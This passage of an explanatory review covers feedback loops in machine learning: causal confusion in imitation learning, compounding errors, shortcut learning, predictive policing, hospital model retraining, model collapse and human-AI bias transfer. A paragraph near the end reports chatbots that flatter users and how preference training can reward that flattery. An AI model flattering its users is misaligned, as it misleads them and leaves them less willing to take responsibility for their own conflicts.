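De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in simple control tasks and video games by displaying the player's previous action on the screen. In Pong, models with this extra information predicted the expert's moves on held-back recordings better than models without it, but played worse. They also point to an earlier driving experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A model that received the car's recent path fitted the recordings better than one that did not, but it drove only about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4, with wide variation). Recordings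 alone cannot in general separate a cause from something that merely accompanies it, so de Haan and colleagues recommend intervening, for instance by switching the light on and off and asking what the expert would do.

Some researchers reject the causal explanation and attribute these failures to distribution shift, meaning that the model gets into situations that the expert never did. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) mentions the dispute and concludes that the problem remains "a standing hazard of imitation learning" under either name. The paper adds a case that no amount of data can fix. A robot's main model proposes a movement, a human operator overrides it, and a small add-on model learns the correction, which is the operator's movement minus the proposed one. If the proposal was 3 and the operator chose 5, the correction is 2.

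If the add-on model also receives the proposal as an input, it can produce the "minus 3" by copying that input with the sign reversed. The main model's contribution then cancels out, and the add-on model has to learn the operator's entire 5 from the camera images. Guo and colleagues prove that this task is equivalent to imitating the operator from scratch, so they withhold the proposal from the add-on model. With their full method and two hours of human data, a robot's success rate at a socket-insertion task rose from 10.0% to 53.3%.

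### How small misreadings compound

A driver who drifts slightly off the lane sees a road that no careful expert recorded. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much this can matter. Let ε be the probability that the model departs from the expert at any one step, measured in the situations that the expert encounters, and let T be the number of steps. The probability that the first departure comes at step t is at most ε. In the worst case, the model is lost from then on and gets all the remaining T − t + 1 steps wrong. Adding up the possibilities gives

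ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

or roughly half of εT². If errors are likelier near the start, when more steps remain to be spoiled, the total can be higher, and the general bound is εT². Doubling the length of the task therefore multiplies the bound by four.

The table uses an error rate of 0.001 and compares two extremes with the bound.

| Steps | Expected wrong steps if the model recovers at once | If it never recovers | Bound, εT² |
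|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

At 1,000 steps the bound equals the length of the task, so it rules out nothing. The middle column is more informative. There, a model that scores 99.9% on the expert's recordings may make one mistake or several hundred, depending on what happens after the first mistake.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that the quadratic growth does occur in some tasks, and they show how to avoid it. If the model's error rate is ε in the situations it gets itself into, and an expert could recover from any single mistake with the loss of at most u steps, then over T steps the model loses at most uTε more steps than the expert. With u at 5, that is five steps in the 1,000-step example. A low error rate in those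 situations is hard to achieve because the expert's recordings do not contain them. Their method, DAgger, reduces error through a feedback loop in which the model drives, the expert says what to do in each situation that results, and the model is retrained with those answers added to its training data.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) argues that the long-influential quadratic bound makes plain imitation look worse than it is. Ross and Bagnell took the error rate as given, whereas Foster and colleagues ask how the total loss depends on the number of recordings. They assume an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, a single model for every step, a suitable training loss and candidate models that include the expert's own behaviour. Under these assumptions, the loss grows only in proportion to T, and it need not grow with T at all if the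 total reward at stake is fixed. Their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game supported these results. For experts who vary their actions, however, quadratic growth can be unavoidable. Foster and colleagues also accept that imitation is probably unstable in practice, for reasons that existing theory is too coarse to capture.

Language models can also create unfamiliar inputs for themselves, because each new answer depends partly on the text they have already produced. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best, which answered without writing out any reasoning, had less than a 50% chance of making no errors in 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99.9% per turn,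 the chance would have stayed above 50% for about 690 turns.

The models' accuracy per turn fell as the runs went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen proportion of errors. At turn 100, models were less accurate the more errors they had in their history. Even with an error-free history, they were somewhat less accurate than at the start, so length alone accounted for part of the decline. Larger models managed longer runs but were no less sensitive to past errors. Past errors did not affect models that reasoned before answering.

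### Whether larger models still take shortcuts

Many classic demonstrations used models that are tiny by current standards. Recent tests suggest that greater size alone does not remove the problem, though reasoning sometimes helps.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, studied a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In MNLI, an older dataset for this task, words like "not" strongly hint at contradiction. When the researchers deleted every noun, the systems that answered directly kept 36% to 72% of their above-chance performance on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, whose writers had tried to fool strong models. Model size made little difference in one comparison on MNLI, where the 7-billion-parameter version of a model kept 68% and the 32-billion-parameter version kept 70%.

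To check whether the models had memorised a familiar test, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis prepared 368 new questions that no model could have seen. With the nouns deleted, all eight large language models kept more of their performance on new questions in MNLI's style than on questions without its hints. Deleting the small grammatical words that carry the hints reversed the advantage. The one model that reasoned before answering had kept similar shares of its performance on the two older tests (43% and 38%), but on the new questions it followed the same pattern as the other seven. These results establish that models can use the hints when little else is left, but not that they rely on them when the whole sentence is available. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis think the results reveal more about the test than about the models.

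Planting a shortcut during training gives more direct evidence that a model relies on it. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) trained models with a signal that always agreed with the right answer, then broke the link. Models that wrote out their working step by step often kept following the signal, while a recursive design that hid the signal was much more stable. *Chimera* (2025) removed the diagrams that questions referred to and found that vision-language models could still answer from the wording of the questions and options alone. Among the 15 models, larger ones tended to rely less on wording.

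Adding data from more sources can even create shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) traces them to too little variety within each dataset and large differences between datasets. If one laboratory films only cups, always from the left, and another films only plates, always from the right, the camera angle predicts the task, and a robot may rely on the angle and ignore its instructions.

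*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model can learn to misread prompts during the training that turns it into an assistant. Developers assemble this training from separate datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour, and the model may learn to produce the behaviour when a prompt resembles the dataset's style rather than when the behaviour is appropriate. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote program code in response to a list of everyday plans that began with "if". Murray and colleagues found these cases with an automated search for failures, so their counts do not indicate how often ordinary users would encounter one. Rephrasing the prompts reduced the failures only slightly, so they did not depend mainly on the exact wording. In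 an open model with public training data, the researchers could often trace the behaviour to a particular pattern in the data.

An operator also cannot always work out the right correction afterwards. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) study a method that changes the suspected cue in several copies of a question and takes a weighted average of the model's answers. They prove that some set of weights gives the best possible prediction that ignores the cue. But those weights depend on the training distribution, and in general nobody can recover them from the finished model and a batch of unlabelled new cases.

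### Four clues and a low prior

Even a system that uses the right evidence, rather than shortcuts, can combine it badly. Bayes' rule, from probability theory, provides a standard for comparison. It multiplies the initial odds that a hypothesis is true by how many times likelier each new clue is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

Take a hypothesis with a prior probability of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and four independent clues, each five times likelier if it is true. The odds become

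(1 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5) / 99 = 625/99

which is a probability of about 86%. Along the way it passes through 4.8%, 20% and 56%. No single clue is decisive, and after two of them the hypothesis is still probably false.

A system might instead judge each clue separately. The first clue raises the probability to 4.8%, so an innocent explanation is still about 20 times as likely. The system accepts that explanation, treats the clue as settled and returns to 1%. It does the same with every later clue, no matter how many there are. Each judgment is reasonable given a single clue, but the system errs by discarding the small remaining doubt each time. Similarly, before a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018, a self-driving test car discarded an object's tracking history whenever it reclassified the object.

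If a hypothesis is false despite several clues that support it, the innocent explanations for those clues must all be true at once. Suppose there are four independent clues, and each turns up half the time when the hypothesis is true and a tenth of the time when it is false. All four will turn up together in 1 case out of 16 when the hypothesis is true, and in 1 out of 10,000 when it is false. The same calculation applies when an AI agent has to decide whether a website is real or part of a test.

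A system can legitimately explain the clues away by finding one cause that accounts for all of them. Suppose that, when the hypothesis is false, there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of a sensor fault that would produce all four clues. The probability of the hypothesis then drops from 86% to about 36%. Because the possible fault means the clues are not fully independent, a system that multiplied their likelihoods as if they were would be overconfident.

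The starting probability also matters. If the situation appeared in one of every 10,000 training cases, a system may start at 0.01% instead of 1%, and the same four clues then raise the probability only to about 6%. That estimate is correct for the training setting but too low if the situation is more common where the system now operates, even though every calculation is sound.

### Accurate outputs, wrong meaning

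A system may read its surroundings correctly and still mislead whoever receives its output. UNIDIR's primer gives the example of programs that American courts and parole boards have used to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend. Users took the score as the likelihood of another crime, but the programs predicted another arrest, which depends on the police as well as the prisoner.

Suppose 40% of released prisoners in each of two districts commit another crime, and police arrest half of those reoffenders in the first district and a quarter in the second. An accurate program will estimate the risk of arrest at 20% in the first district and 10% in the second, and arrest records will confirm both figures. A judge who reads these figures as the risk of crime will underestimate that risk in both districts and think prisoners from the first are twice as dangerous, although there is no difference.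 UNIDIR points out that users who misunderstood the score did not apply what they knew about uneven policing. A judge who knew that the score predicted arrests could have allowed for the difference in policing.

A monitoring program that treats uncertainty about a person's identity as the probability that the person is a terrorist will make errors in both directions. It will consistently rate people with few official records as dangerous and give a low score to a known terrorist with a clear photograph on file. If the system got better at identifying people, it would lower the scores of everyone it learned to recognise, including the terrorist.

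A commander who misunderstands how a weapon sorts ships may see it fire on friendly ships inside the perimeter and ignore hostile ones just outside. UNIDIR suggests this is better described as a user failure than as a fault in the algorithm, but the errors are just as regular under either description.

A misread output can also start a loop like the one in the patrol model, if police take a person's high arrest score as a sign of criminality and watch that person more closely.

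## Simulations of repeated deployment and retraining

Mathematical results on feedback loops rely on assumptions that simplify the algebra. Researchers have also simulated these loops, often with real records and real learning programs. The simulations can show that a loop is enough to cause an error under the rules the researchers chose, but not that the loop is equally strong in a real deployment, because the researchers also chose its strength, such as how many extra crimes a patrol finds or how often a doctor acts on a false alarm.

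### Patrols in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, ran PredPol's published algorithm on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. The algorithm treats crimes somewhat like earthquakes, which tend to have aftershocks nearby. It divides the city into squares (150 metres on a side in this case) and predicts a crime rate for each:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the square's background rate and each tᵢ is the time of an earlier recorded crime. A new record immediately raises the prediction by θω, and the effect then fades at a speed set by ω, so recent records count for more than older ones.

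Lum and Isaac predicted which squares the algorithm would have flagged for extra patrols on each day of 2011. To compare this with actual drug use, they built a simulated population that matched Oakland's census profile and assigned drug use to it at rates from a national health survey. Estimated use was about the same across racial groups, but patrols would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents.

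That result did not involve feedback. Two clusters of neighbourhoods already had about 200 times as many recorded drug arrests as the areas outside them, and the algorithm reproduced the pattern. In a further run, Lum and Isaac added feedback by increasing the crimes observed in each flagged square by 20% and using the extra crimes in later predictions. The algorithm then predicted with increasing confidence that crime was concentrated in the squares it had flagged. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum argues that such feedback would make even representative records unrepresentative. This is plausible, but the Oakland run did not test it because it began with skewed records.

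In Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol objected that it does not predict drug crimes, because police can enforce drug laws selectively. Lum and Isaac had chosen drug crime because the health survey gave them an estimate that did not come from the police. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, cites emails in which a PredPol lobbyist listed drug crime among the predictions offered to San Francisco's police. The Markup (2021) noted the more basic limitation that the study did not involve predictions from a deployed system. Lum and Isaac also assumed the 20% figure rather than measuring it.

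Ensign and colleagues came closer to a test with clean data in their urn simulations. They took the estimated rates of drug use as the true crime rates, so the busiest region should have received 56.7% of the patrols when paired with the second busiest. Past records gave it 62% of the pair's incidents, so the starting point was nearly right. To imitate PredPol's limited memory, they gave each ball in the urn a 1% chance of disappearing every day. In 1,000 runs of 1,000 days each, the share of patrols going to the busiest region still climbed toward 100%.

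Giving residents' reports the same weight as patrol discoveries again left a limited error. Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the busiest region a share of about 60% instead of the correct 56.7%. When the other region is chosen at random, the share is about 66% instead of 61%.

They then replaced the urn with PredPol's algorithm and simulated a year of patrols 300 times. The true crime rates and starting records were the same each time, but the share of patrols sent to each area varied widely from run to run. The algorithm remained prone to runaway feedback even with many reports from residents. A real police department sees only one such year, so it has no other runs to compare it with.

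### Recommendations

A recommender system also learns from behaviour that it has influenced. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated 100 users with fixed tastes, so any change in their behaviour had to come from what the system showed them. Each round, ten new items arrived and each user chose one item they had not chosen before. Users had a good but imperfect idea of what they would like and favoured items near the top of the list. An item in tenth place had to look about six times as appealing as the top item to be chosen over it.

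Chaney and colleagues compared four common kinds of recommender with one that ranked items at random and an ideal one that used every user's true tastes. They paired each user with the most similar other user and calculated their overlap by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen. If two users each chose 50 items and had 20 in common, the overlap is 20/80, or 25%. People with similar tastes should often choose the same things, so the researchers measured how far the overlap exceeded that under the ideal recommender.

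When the recommenders were trained only once, users became slightly too alike and then returned to the ideal level of similarity. All four ordinary recommenders made users more alike than their tastes justified when retrained every round. This excess similarity grew with each cycle, with no corresponding benefit to users. Users who benefited least from their choices were generally those whose behaviour had moved closest to their neighbours'.

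The two conditions also differed in how much data the systems had at the start. The systems that trained once did so after 50 rounds of behaviour without recommendations, while the others had only ten such rounds before retraining began. Some of the excess may therefore come from having less initial data. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that reweighting the data to account for the system's influence could both make users less alike and serve them better.

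The simulation by Pagan and colleagues separates effects that a real platform would mix together. In the simulation, a platform decides which of its 1,000 users see a single item, such as a video. The users belong to two groups, one of which is less interested in the item on average. The table omits the feature loop, which corrected its own error, and shows the other four loops.

| What the recommendation changes | Rule | Result |
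|---|---|---|
| Who stays on the platform | Users who are not shown the item leave, and newcomers tend to come from the larger group | The less interested group shrinks from 504 users to 89 in 10,000 steps |
| What users like | Seeing the item raises interest, and not seeing it lowers interest | Interests polarise |
| What enters the training data | The platform learns only from users who saw the item | Errors soon vanish for the keener group but persist much longer for the other |
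| Whether users click | Showing the item makes a click 20% more likely, and not showing it makes one 20% less likely | Estimated interest settles about 0.2 too high for one group and 0.2 too low for the other, on a scale from 0 to 1 |

In the last case the retrained model predicts clicks correctly. Its error can be seen only by comparing its predictions with users' real interest, which a simulation records but a platform cannot observe. Pagan and colleagues chose the rules to illustrate each loop, so the effect sizes are not estimates for any actual platform.

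### Hospital records that a model helped to write

*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) studies a model that predicts whether an intensive care patient will die within 48 hours. If the model wrongly predicts death, doctors may move the patient to palliative care, and the patient may then die. The record would then show a correct prediction, and the next version of the model would be trained on it.

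The researchers used about 31,000 cases from MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records. They trained models on the earliest years, then updated them annually and tested each version on the following year's patients, up to 2019. In the main runs, every false prediction of death became a recorded death. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die with ordinary care and the model wrongly flags 20% of the other 900. The records will then show 280 deaths instead of 100, and all 180 false alarms will appear as correct predictions.

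The models got worse over the years at predicting the original outcomes, although their scores on the altered records could look stable or even improve. The threshold for predicting death made a large difference. A threshold chosen to maximise F1, a common accuracy score, produced false alarms for 19% of survivors, while one that reduced this to 9% gave better average performance after 2002. When there were many false alarms, larger networks deteriorated more because they could fit the altered records more closely.

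Adam and colleagues also compared two ways of halving the number of altered records. In the first, the model wrongly flagged 20% of survivors, but only a random half of those flags became recorded deaths. In the second, it wrongly flagged 10%, and all of those flags became recorded deaths. Both altered about the same number of records at the first update, but performance fell considerably less in the first case. Leaving a random half of the wrongly flagged records unaltered made the errors less systematic, while the stricter threshold left a consistent group of patients whom the model always got wrong.

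Adam and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a worst case, in which doctors follow every false alarm and every such patient dies. They also left out correct warnings that save lives, which skew the records in the opposite direction, much as intensive care made asthma look protective in the pneumonia records. If a hospital fits a new risk score to records made while doctors acted on the old one, the new score may rate patients like those the doctors saved as low-risk, and doctors may stop treating them. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021) describe this kind of miscalibration in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, where a new score replaces one that already guides treatment.

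Akhil Vaid and colleagues (2023) simulated hospitals in which doctors act on predictions to improve care. According to HealthITAnalytics' *Predictive Models May Negatively Impact the Performance of Future Tools*, the changed outcomes enter the electronic health record, become a new baseline, and can alter how later models perform. This can affect even models with a different purpose. If an alert for kidney failure prevents many deaths, a mortality model trained afterwards may learn that poor kidney function is not very dangerous. It would then underestimate the risk whenever the alert was switched off, even if nobody had retrained the alert itself.

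Colacci (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, suggests retraining without the outcomes that the model may have influenced. However, the patients whose care changed are often the ones at highest risk, and removing them creates selective labels.

### Models that label their own training data

In the hospital simulations, the model's influence passes through a doctor's decision. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied a more direct route, in which people post a model's outputs online and developers collect them as training data. Each round adds m new examples labeled by humans and k labeled by the current model to the existing data, and the developers train a new model on all of it.

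Whether errors grow depends largely on how the model labels ambiguous inputs. Suppose a photograph of a healthcare worker could show either a nurse or a doctor, and two thirds of such photographs in the training data are labeled "nurse". A model that always gives the likelier answer labels every new photograph of this kind "nurse", so the next dataset has too many nurse labels. A model that answers "nurse" two thirds of the time makes more mistakes on individual photographs but leaves the proportion unchanged. Taori and Hashimoto call a training method consistently calibrated if the proportions in its models' outputs stay within a small distance δ of those in whatever data the models were trained on.

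The total error then has a limit. If the proportions in the dataset have drifted by D, the next model's outputs are off by at most D + δ, and those outputs make up a share q = k/(m + k) of new data. The drift stops growing when D = q(D + δ), which puts the model's own error at

D + δ = δ/(1 − q) = δ(m + k)/m

This is the same sum that gave the resting point of the video forecasts, with q in place of e. The error can at most double if models supply half of the new labels, and it can grow fivefold if they supply 80%.

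Taori and Hashimoto tested this on three tasks.

| Task | Rounds | Share of new labels from the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures, half of them of dogs | 90 | 50% or 80% | "Dog" answers rise by 0.3 or 0.8 percentage points |
| Labelling the people in photographs of activities where about 70% are women | 16 | 50% or 80% | "Female" answers rise from 90% to 95% or 97% |
| Completing sentences by sampling likely words | 13 | 80% | Quotation marks per text rise from 0.4 to 0.6 |
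| Completing sentences by searching for the likeliest text | 13 | 80% | Quotation marks per text rise from 2.5 to 5.7 |

The picture classifier stayed stable even though it always gave its most likely answer. Networks that fit their training examples very closely often reproduce the proportions in the data, as if they were sampling. The photograph labeller did not reproduce them. Its first version already answered "female" 20 percentage points too often, and in activities where men predominated, its answers shifted towards "male". GPT-2, a small language model by current standards, generated the sentences. Under the search method, GPT-2 exceeded even the theoretical limit, probably because its calibration was not guaranteed.

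A stable model could still be inaccurate. With sampling, the share of toxic completions stayed at 14.5% for 13 rounds, below the 23% among human-written completions. The picture classifier's overall accuracy improved steadily because it had ten times as much data by the end, but its bias toward dogs grew, which a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed.

### Model collapse

Taori and Hashimoto kept the old data and added human labels every round. Without such data, retraining can lead to "model collapse", a term Shumailov and colleagues made widely known in 2024 with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. As *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises their result, rare events disappear from the outputs of successive models and the models' behaviour narrows.

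Collapse can arise simply because samples are finite, a factor that Hardt's analysis left out. Suppose one of 100 genuine sentences contains a certain phrase. A model trained on them uses the phrase in 1% of its sentences and writes 100 new ones, which become the only training data for the next model. The chance that none of the new sentences contains the phrase is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, no later model in the chain can recover the phrase.

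The sampling error in each round is random, and the phrase's average share across many chains stays at 1%. But in any one chain the phrase eventually disappears or takes over completely, and it disappears in 99% of them. The loop turns random errors into a systematic loss of rare things. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists two further sources of error: limits on what a model can represent and imperfections in how it learns.

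Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 with *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, arguing that collapse is avoidable if developers accumulate data instead of replacing it. In the example, the genuine sentence with the phrase then stays in the training data permanently. Each new batch is also a smaller part of the total. The second batch makes up half of the collection, the third a third, and so on, and the variance that each batch adds shrinks with the square of its share. If the sampling variance of the original 100 sentences counts as 1, the total can never exceed

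1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

With replacement, each new generation adds fresh variance at full size, at least until the phrase becomes very rare or very common.

Accumulating data protects less well against systematic error than against random error. If every model errs by δ in the same direction, the total shift is δ(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit but slowly, reaching only about 5.2δ after 100 terms. Taori and Hashimoto's more detailed bound takes this form when no new human labels arrive and each batch is as large as the original dataset. Limiting systematic error may therefore require new human data as well as the original data.

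Papers from 2026 largely agree on the extreme cases. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable in a standard statistical model when generated data fully replace real data, and argues that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) attributes stability to the quality of the first model, the proportion of real data kept and how the sample size changes over time.

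*Context Collapse* cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt a model's progress. The proof is about whether a model keeps improving as its dataset grows. It is compatible with the benefit of keeping 1% real data, which is about whether errors build up over generations.

Definitions of collapse differ in a similar way. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if its error is much larger than it would have been with the same amount of natural data. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) requires performance on held-out data to decline. A model that has stopped improving could therefore count as collapsed under the first definition but not the second. Taori and Hashimoto's image classifier did not collapse under the second definition, since its accuracy rose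 by 2.4 percentage points when humans supplied half of the new labels and by 1.6 points when they supplied a fifth.

The instruction-tuning paper also describes a safer way to use generated data. A model helps produce new questions, a trusted labeller supplies verified answers, and developers train a fresh copy of the same base model on everything verified so far. The labeller's checking adds information from outside the loop, and starting from a fresh copy prevents errors in one model's weights from passing directly to the next.

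*SynthSentry* (2026) points out that such remedies assume the developer controls the loop, knows which model generated the data, or has correct labels. A developer who collects text from the web may have none of these advantages. That developer can keep an old collection of human writing but may not know how much of each new collection came from earlier models.

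## Controlled experiments with people, users and AI agents

Researchers can measure the strength of a feedback loop in an experiment, but have to assume it in a simulation. They randomly assign people, days or programs to the system under test or to an alternative, then compare the results. Repeated retraining is hard to assign randomly, so most of the experiments cover only one part of a loop, such as how a forecast affects arrests or how a model's answers affect its users.

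### Patrol maps in Los Angeles

*Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) describes a test of the forecasting algorithm behind PredPol in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. For each shift, the algorithm and a human crime analyst each independently marked 20 squares, 150 metres on a side, as likely places for burglary, car theft or theft from cars. A random draw decided which map the officers received that day. The two maps looked alike, and the officers did not know there were two kinds. Commanders encouraged them to patrol the squares whenever they had time.

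In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) compared the arrests on the trial's 510 days. They scaled their counts to allow for unequal numbers of days, and the table adds up the scaled counts for the three divisions.

| | Analyst's map | Algorithm's map |
|---|---|---|
| All arrests | 5,470 | 5,325 |
| Black / Latino / white share | 41% / 45% / 14% | 41% / 46% / 13% |
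| Arrests inside the marked squares | 169 | 326 |
| Black / Latino / white share | 49% / 40% / 12% | 56% / 34% / 10% |

Neither difference in racial make-up was statistically significant. Arrests inside the squares roughly doubled on algorithm days, but the algorithm's squares also had more reported crime. Officers made about as many arrests per crime on algorithm days as on other days in two divisions, and fewer in the third.

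But the division-wide comparison could not have revealed much, because only about 6% of the arrests on algorithm days took place inside the marked squares. A shift of ten percentage points there would have moved the overall figure by about 0.6 points. Inside the squares, Black people made up a larger share of arrests on algorithm days. With so few arrests, chance could easily produce a gap of that size, but a real difference cannot be ruled out either. Brantingham and colleagues add that they had no data on stops and searches and could not tell whether arrests were biased under both maps. Two of the three researchers, Brantingham and Mohler, co-founded PredPol, as they disclose in the journal version.

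### Why the trial did not test the loop

Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) object in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* that the trial did not examine where police would concentrate after long use. The objection is serious because any feedback loop would have affected both sides of the trial's comparison. At 4 a.m. every day, the software refitted the model on the previous 365 days of reported crime, regardless of which map officers had used on those days. If Monday's patrols changed the records, Tuesday's forecast would reflect the change even if analysts had drawn Monday's map. The analysts also worked from recent crime reports.

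Mohler and colleagues assumed that one day's patrols did not affect the next day's crime, and they suggested that future trials could randomise by week to reduce any carry-over. Randomising by week would not be enough to test the feedback loop. Each district would need its own model, trained only on that district's records, and the trial would have to run long enough for the models to diverge.

The trial gives some evidence of the loop's direction. Lum and Isaac's Oakland simulation assumed that patrols add to recorded crime. The Los Angeles forecasts used crimes that victims report, and patrols seem to have reduced those. Mohler and colleagues estimate that the algorithm's maps cut crime by 7.4% at the average amount of patrol time. The analysts' maps had a smaller effect that could have been zero, but the estimates were too imprecise to establish that the algorithm did better. If patrols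 lower the number of reports from a square, its next forecast falls, so the loop is balancing. It can still cause an error, because the square will look safer than it would be without the patrols, much as intensive care made asthma look protective.

In *Algorithmic Policing*, Jabri (2023) found signs of both self-correcting and self-reinforcing feedback in one American jurisdiction with more than a million residents. In November 2019, its police added two kinds of burglary to the crimes that PredPol used for daytime forecasts. PredPol kept calculating map squares under the old settings but stopped sending them to officers, so Jabri could compare the squares officers received before the change with those they would otherwise have received after it. Marking a square reduced serious property and violent crime by about three incidents per 1,000 squares, while recorded traffic incidents appeared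 to increase. A forecast based on serious crime would therefore tend to correct itself, whereas one based on offences that officers discover could reinforce itself. Nobody randomised the change, although the official in charge told Jabri that its timing was arbitrary.

Jabri also found that marking a square widened the gap between Black and white people in arrests for serious violent crime and in traffic incidents. This is compatible with the Los Angeles result because Jabri compared marked squares with unmarked ones, while officers in Los Angeles had marked squares every day and only the method of choosing them varied. An algorithm could widen disparities wherever it sends patrols and still be no worse than an analyst.

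Semsar and colleagues' simulation of Baltimore suggests that the length of a trial could affect its results. Over 300 simulated days, predictive policing was fairer and more accurate on average than an older method based on maps of past crime, but its bias grew faster. The trials in the three Los Angeles divisions were shorter, lasting between 167 and 239 days each. In some runs of the simulation, the extra patrols went to white neighbourhoods, unlike in Oakland.

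### A slight bias passed from people to a model and back

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, traced a bias from one group of people to a model and then to another group of people. Their experiments involved 1,401 participants in total. In the main experiment, participants saw a set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, so an unbiased judge would answer "more sad" 50% of the time.

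| Who judged the faces | Answers of "more sad" |
|---|---|
| 50 people working alone | 53% |
| A neural network trained on those people's 5,000 answers | 65% |
| 50 new people, before they saw any of the network's answers | 50% |
| The same 50 people, first block of trials with the network | 51% |
| The same 50 people, last block of trials with the network | 61% |

The new participants gave their own answer to each set of faces before they saw the network's, and the table includes only those first answers. Their own judgement had therefore shifted, and they were not just copying the network case by case.

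Glickman and Sharot also ran the chain with people in place of the network. A second group studied the first group's answers and then answered "more sad" 55% of the time. A third group, which saw the second group's answers, stayed at about 51%. The network was more influential because its answers leaned further in one direction and because people deferred to it more, changing their answer in 33% of disagreements with the network but only 11% of disagreements with another person. When the researchers told participants that the network was a person, the share of "more sad" answers in the last block reached only 55%.

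The network enlarged the bias because people's answers were noisy. Suppose that 53% of the training labels are "more sad" and that the faces give no clue to the label. A program that randomly answers "more sad" 53% of the time will match about 50% of the labels, while one that always answers "more sad" will match 53%. Training for accuracy therefore favours the more extreme program. When Glickman and Sharot trained the network on random labels with a 3-point lean towards "more sad", it answered "more sad" every time. When they trained it on labels that were correct except for the same lean, its bias stayed at 3 points. Taori and Hashimoto's simulated labeller also enlarged bias when it always gave the more likely answer for an ambiguous photograph.

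The participants' labels leaned slightly toward sadness. When trained on fully correct labels, the network was 96% accurate and almost unbiased. In a further experiment, which used no training data, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were drifting to the right, and the researchers programmed one algorithm to overestimate it by about 25 points. After 30 trials with this algorithm, people's own estimates were 2.7 points too high, compared with 0.6 before. In a follow-up with more trials, the algorithm raised estimates by about 5 points, so people still absorbed only part of the error. An algorithm that was always right reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The participants thought that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the two effects were equally large.

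Glickman and Sharot did not retrain the network on the second group's answers, so the experiment stopped just before completing the feedback loop. It supports the assumption, common in simulations, that people take on a model's errors, but it does not show whether the bias would keep growing over further rounds. The first group, who worked alone, also lost most of their bias with practice, answering "more sad" 57% of the time in the first block and 52% afterwards.

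Similar effects have appeared with more realistic material. Glickman and Sharot asked Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, for photographs of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed white men. Participants who saw such images became more likely to pick a white man when asked which of six people was probably a financial manager, while those who saw abstract patterns did not. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes a laboratory experiment in which people took on the biases of a simulated hiring assistant. Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) found in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* that the effect can also reverse for stereotypes.

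Chatbots that flatter their users could create a feedback loop through training. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, an article on chatbots and mental health, summarises a 2026 experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which flattering answers made people less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict. People nevertheless trusted and preferred the flattering chatbots, so training a model on its users' preferences would reward flattery. This risk became familiar in 2025, when an update made ChatGPT excessively flattering.

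### Bots with real viewing histories

It is hard to tell how much a recommender system influences its users, because they might have chosen the same items without it. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of a shopper who looks at winter gloves on Amazon and clicks on a recommended hat. The shopper might have searched for a hat anyway, so counting such clicks overstates the recommender's effect.

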